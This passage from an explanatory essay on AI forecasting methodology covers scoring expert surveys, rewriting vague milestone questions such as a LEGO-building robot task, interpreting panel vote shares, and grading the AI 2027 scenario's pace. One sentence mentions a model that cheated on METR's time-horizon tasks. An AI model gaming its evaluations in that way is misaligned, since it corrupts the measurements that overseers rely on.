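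For individual tasks, the same method gives a benchmark that readers can calculate before looking at the new answers. In 2023, respondents put even odds on AI being able to wire a house within 17 years, by late 2040. If the yearly chance of reaching the milestone was constant and there was no news, their answer in December 2024 should have been late 2041, still 17 years away. An answer of early 2041 would mean that they had become slightly more optimistic, even though it is later than the date they gave in 2023.

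The long gap before publication matters most for tasks that respondents expected AI to reach soon. Suppose that in December 2024 they gave a task a median wait of two years. If that forecast was well calibrated and the yearly chance was constant, there was about a 45% chance that AI would reach the task before the results came out in September 2026. Readers might then see a forecast of late 2026 for something AI could already do, and wrongly conclude that the respondents were ill-informed when they answered. Printing the date of the answers beside each forecast, along with whether AI can now do the task, would prevent that mistake.

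## Writing milestone questions that can be scored later

Many scoring disputes begin with a task description that doesn't specify a test, so the scorer has to invent one. People who write new questions can prevent some of these disputes by specifying the test, and people who score an existing vague prediction can sometimes make it more precise. For example, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" in terms specific enough to be proved true or false. It also expresses a wish that Anthropic had made intermediate predictions, which readers could have checked earlier.

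### Rewriting the LEGO task

ESPAI's LEGO task is to assemble any set with non-specialised robot hardware. It is hard to score because "any" covers thousands of sets, there is no time limit, and a scorer has to decide which hardware is specialised. The table shows one way to rewrite the task.

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | One robot on public sale, with no parts made for LEGO. Its makers may train it on older sets. Nobody controls or touches it during a build. |
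| Test | Organisers draw twenty sets at random from the past year's releases with 200 to 1,000 pieces. The robot must build at least 18 without an error. Each robot gets one attempt a year. |
| Human comparison | Each build takes at most twice the median time of ten adults building that set for the first time. |
| Evidence | The makers publish uncut video of all twenty builds by the deadline. |
| Judge | Three roboticists, named in advance and with no stake in a robot company, decide by majority within 60 days. |
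| Deadlines | Respondents give a probability for the end of 2027, 2028, 2030, 2033 and 2036. |
| Opening question | "How likely is it that a robot has already done this? If you have one in mind, name it." |

The limits on the system exclude a machine built only to press bricks together and a robot that a person controls remotely. The sale requirement makes the forecast depend partly on the robot market, because a lab may have a better general-purpose robot that it doesn't sell. Without that requirement, though, the judges would again have to argue about what counts as specialised.

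Nobody can test a robot on every set, so the rewrite uses a random sample. A robot that builds 90% of such sets correctly has a 68% chance of getting at least 18 out of 20. At 80% the chance is 21%, and at 70% it is about 4%. The number of attempts also matters, because the makers of the 80% robot would have a 68% chance of passing at least once if they could try five times before a deadline. The sample leaves out the largest sets covered by "any", which have thousands of pieces and may be the hardest to build. Forecasts for the new version should be earlier on that account, and they are not directly comparable with the ESPAI dates.

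The human comparison rules out a robot that needs a week for a set that takes a person two hours. It also rules out a slow robot that never makes a mistake, even though that robot may have all the dexterity the survey was meant to measure.

If a question requires public video, judges don't have to take a company's word for the result. But the question no longer measures feasibility, because it resolves "no" if a lab could pass but never tries. A yearly contest with a prize would help, provided the best labs entered.

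A milestone question can be hard to score even when the evidence is public. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits her January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of news about AI proving theorems, she decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but then found the matter more ambiguous. Such a question has to specify how much human help is allowed and whether submission, acceptance or publication counts.

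Naming the judges in advance keeps anyone from picking them to suit the result, but the organisers need a way to replace a judge who is unavailable in 2036. The judges still have some discretion, for example over whether a loose brick is an error. Question writers can narrow that discretion by listing the evidence that would change a verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) includes such a list for each of its verdicts on an essay that predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027.

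With a single deadline, a forecast can be nearly right and still score badly. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a robot will pass by the end of 2030 and one passes a week later, her Brier score is 0.64. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a curve that gives a probability for every date. Asking about several deadlines brings most of the same benefit without a curve. If she also gave 90% for the end of 2033, that forecast scores 0.01. But each respondent then has to give more numbers, and so has time for fewer tasks.

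The opening question separates what respondents know from what they predict. Levermore wanted surveys to include questions like this about what has already happened. Asking for a probability lets respondents express doubt, and asking for the robot's name lets the survey team check the claim. But the question may suggest to some people that a robot has already succeeded. If a confident "yes" lets respondents skip the five deadlines, people in a hurry also have a reason to give it.

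Even a clear test can stop measuring the ability that mattered. LEGO presumably stands in for the more general skill of following instructions to put small, unfamiliar objects together. A company that wants the prize can train its robot on thousands of older sets until it passes, even if the robot still can't assemble a chair. The verdict would be correct, but of little use to anyone planning a factory. One remedy is to keep the loose question beside the strict one and also ask forecasters how likely it is that a robot that passes could assemble furniture it has never seen. If their answers are low, readers would have reason not to make much of a pass.

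### Forecasting a quantity

A survey can also ask what level AI will have reached on some measure by a given date. For example, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 expected the best 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A result on 8 May, during the survey, was already 3.1 hours.

A yes-or-no question about four hours would have had no outcome at that point, but a forecast of the number of hours lets a scorer calculate how much of the expected growth has happened. The median expert expected growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, which is about 1.18 doublings. Within 18 days of the survey's opening, the figure had reached 3.1 hours, which is about 1.05 doublings, or nearly 90% of the expected growth.

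The forecast implies a doubling about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives that as METR's old estimate for time horizons and puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year. At the newer rate, an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to about 7.5 hours by the end of December. The experts may have been extending the older trend, though one jump in May could also be followed by months without another.

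At the end of the year, every respondent gets a score, however fast or slow progress has been. The scorer should measure errors in doublings, because a 3.4-hour forecast is off by a factor of two whether the answer is 1.7 or 6.8 hours. The early-resolution bias remains if the quantity is a record, because the record can pass 3.4 hours in May, but the scorer can't know that it fell short until the end of December.

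Numerical forecasts also show which kinds of progress people misjudge, and by how much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey that asked for them. Respondents were somewhat too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, expecting a best score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%. They were far too pessimistic about the leading AI companies' revenue, expecting only about half of what the companies earned.

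#### Ceilings and changed tests

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Near the ceiling, the score is a poor measure of progress because going from 98% to 99% halves the errors but adds only one point. A ten-year forecast of such a score is nearly useless, since almost everyone can safely answer "almost 100%".

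Time horizons have no upper limit, but the task sets used to measure them do, so testers can only guess at the horizon of a model that completes nearly every task. The number also depends on the testers' rules. For example, METR gave three values for one model that cheated, depending on the rules used.

Test makers also change their tests. The experts' median forecast for the best 2026 score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult competition programming problems, was 14%. A model has scored 33%, but on an earlier set of problems. The experts' forecast was probably too low, but we can't be sure, because the older problems may have been easier or their solutions may have been in the model's training data. METR's January 2026 update also added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimate of the trend became faster. Time horizon forecasts made under the old tasks would then be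 scored on a different test.

Question writers can name the version of the test and ask its makers to keep running new models on it. If the makers run the old and new versions side by side for a while, a scorer can link the two sets of scores, as analysts link old and new survey lists. This works only until scores on the old version reach their ceiling, which may be why the makers replaced it.

The problem that arose with LEGO also applies to benchmarks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, while real work is messier. He reports that on real research tasks inside OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, a forecaster could predict the METR number exactly and still badly mislead a research manager. However,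 his evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not released comparable data.

### Letting a later panel decide

Some milestone descriptions would lose their meaning if rewritten as a test. The Forecasting Research Institute handles some of these by having people vote on them later. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. One question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. Respondents forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality in December 2030.

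The average expert's answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as the chances experts gave each scenario. Readers objected in November 2025, and the blogger titotal published a full account of the error.

One objection was that even the closest scenario may not fit well. If AI has transformed research by 2030 but writes poor novels, panelists might choose the rapid scenario even though part of its description is false.

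The more serious objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give her a 90% chance of winning the election. The three respondents below would all answer 23% if asked for the average share they expect, but they disagree about what will happen.

| What the respondent believes | Expected share for "rapid" | Chance that a majority chooses "rapid" |
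|---|---|---|
| The panel will certainly split, with 23% for "rapid" | 23% | 0% |
| There is a 23% chance that everyone chooses "rapid"; otherwise nobody does | 23% | 23% |
| There is a 40% chance that 56% choose "rapid"; otherwise 1% do | 23% | 40% |

The expected share equals the probability only in the second case, where the panel is sure to be unanimous. In general, an expected share of 23% is consistent with any chance of a majority from zero to almost 46%. The wording also doesn't specify that respondents should give an average, so the second respondent could reasonably have answered 0%, the share she thinks most likely.

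The institute corrected its report and its announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say reality is closest to the rapid scenario. This accurately reflects the question, but it doesn't recover the missing probabilities. To get those, a survey has to ask how likely it is that more than half the panel will choose each scenario. A scorer could then give that answer a Brier score and treat the expected share as a forecast of a quantity.

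A panel can weigh many kinds of evidence, and it can recognise an achievement that no question writer foresaw. But respondents then have to forecast other people's opinions as well as AI progress. By 2030, panelists may be so used to capable AI that they describe progress as moderate when they would have called it rapid in 2025. Some will have left, and the rest may lean towards the scenario they predicted. The institute plans to run its monthly surveys until 2028, so it will have to bring the panel back for the vote. It could test whether standards have shifted by asking new experts to vote too, using only the original descriptions.

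### Grading the overall pace

A detailed scenario can serve as a timetable. The forecasting group AI Futures Project published the best-known example, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from 2025 until AI takes over AI research in 2027. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50*, co-author Eli Lifland said the group knew of no good scenario that tried to play the whole story through.

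AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A pace of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. There are two simple ways to calculate such a ratio:

pace = actual change ÷ forecast change by the same date

pace = months forecast to reach a level ÷ months it really took

In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, so the first formula gives a pace of 2.5/13, or about 0.19. The scenario also had leading companies reaching a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI, worth $300 billion in April, reached $500 billion in October. That took about six months instead of two, so the second formula gives a pace of about 0.33.

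The formulas can disagree when growth is exponential. A quantity forecast to double every four months should be eight times as large after a year. At 65% of that pace, it would be only 3.9 times as large, less than half the forecast level. Taking logarithms before using the first formula makes the two agree.

#### Early and missed items

A milestone that arrives early has a pace above 1, with no upper limit. One due in month ten that arrives in month one has a pace of 10, which is enough to dominate an average. Moderate values can also skew the result. If one milestone arrives twice as fast as forecast and another half as fast, their paces are 2 and 0.5, and the ordinary average is 1.25. The geometric mean is 1, which treats the two evenly.

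An overdue milestone does not yet have a final pace ratio (forecast time divided by actual time). If it was due in month six and hasn't arrived by month nine, its ratio is below 6/9, or 0.67, and keeps falling. A grader who leaves it out, or enters 0.67 as final, makes progress look too fast. Measures such as benchmark scores avoid this problem because a grader can count partial progress toward the target. Counting only milestones that are already due can make progress look too slow, because it leaves out any later ones that arrived early.

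#### Which measures, and whose average

The AI Futures Project's 65% comes from averaging within categories first, which gave results from 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The group preferred the category figures because it considers computing power less central to the pace of AI. That is a sensible reason, but the choice changes the forecast dates considerably. Stretching the scenario's 2027 takeoff at 65% gives late 2027 to mid-2029, while 84% would give about May 2027 to July 2028.

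Either calculation assumes that the pace stays the same. The group instead expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and moved its range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. The blogger Zvi warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that with exponential growth, small changes in acceleration can shift dates dramatically.

Graders also have to decide which version of a forecast to score. METR's 80% time horizon for coding was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasting group's 2025 model, which is the fairer comparison for testing the model. It was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error but is the fairer comparison for testing what readers saw.

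The starting level can matter as much as the growth. One of the AI Futures Project's measures was uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up research on AI software, and the group later decided that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. Suppose the scenario had uplift growing from 1.3 to 1.6, but it really grew from 1.0 to 1.3. Progress would be zero if measured from the original start, but exactly on pace if measured from the corrected one. The group told readers that its grading was arguably too harsh for this reason. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, someone who appears to be one of its members said that a later 17% figure for uplift also mostly reflected a change of mind about the level.

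In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, with a single estimate of about 75%. The rise from 65% in February doesn't show that AI progress sped up, because the group had changed its list of predictions. It had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slow, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, and had begun to grade public and internal uplift separately. Recalculating the February figure on the August list would show how much of the rise came from faster AI progress.

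#### Grading one's own work

Authors who grade their own forecasts know what they meant, but readers have to trust them not to use that knowledge in their own favor. The AI Futures Project was fairly open about its errors. It admitted that some of its correct statements were already true when it published them, and that the race between companies was closer than its scenario predicted. In its August update, it called the mid-2026 section, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects, more of a miss.

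The temptation is easier to see in how the group treated public salience, the measure with the largest error. The group had used a particular survey, which showed no increase, and wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI did seem to be more on people's minds. The group may be right, but people rarely look for a better measure when the first one supports their forecast.

Forecasters who grade themselves also have discretion over how to count partial successes. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits get half credit. The report publishes both figures and its reasons for each verdict, so readers can regrade the list.

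A pace ratio also doesn't measure how accurate the forecasters' beliefs were, because a scenario describes only one of many possible paths. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, was 2030, while the scenario had it in March 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in about March 2028, later than in the scenario but earlier than Lifland's median.

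The assessment of the *AI 2027* scenario changed again in November 2026. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that these estimates would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. At the 75% pace from August, the world would have been about four months behind the scenario by then.

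The two results come from different measures, and outsiders can't fully check the newer one. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report. In an article about OpenAI's research tasks the same month, Naam found that reality was falling further behind the scenario. If the scenario had included a fixed list of measures and weights in April 2025, graders could at least have reported one comparable figure each time and put newer evidence, such as METR's, beside it.
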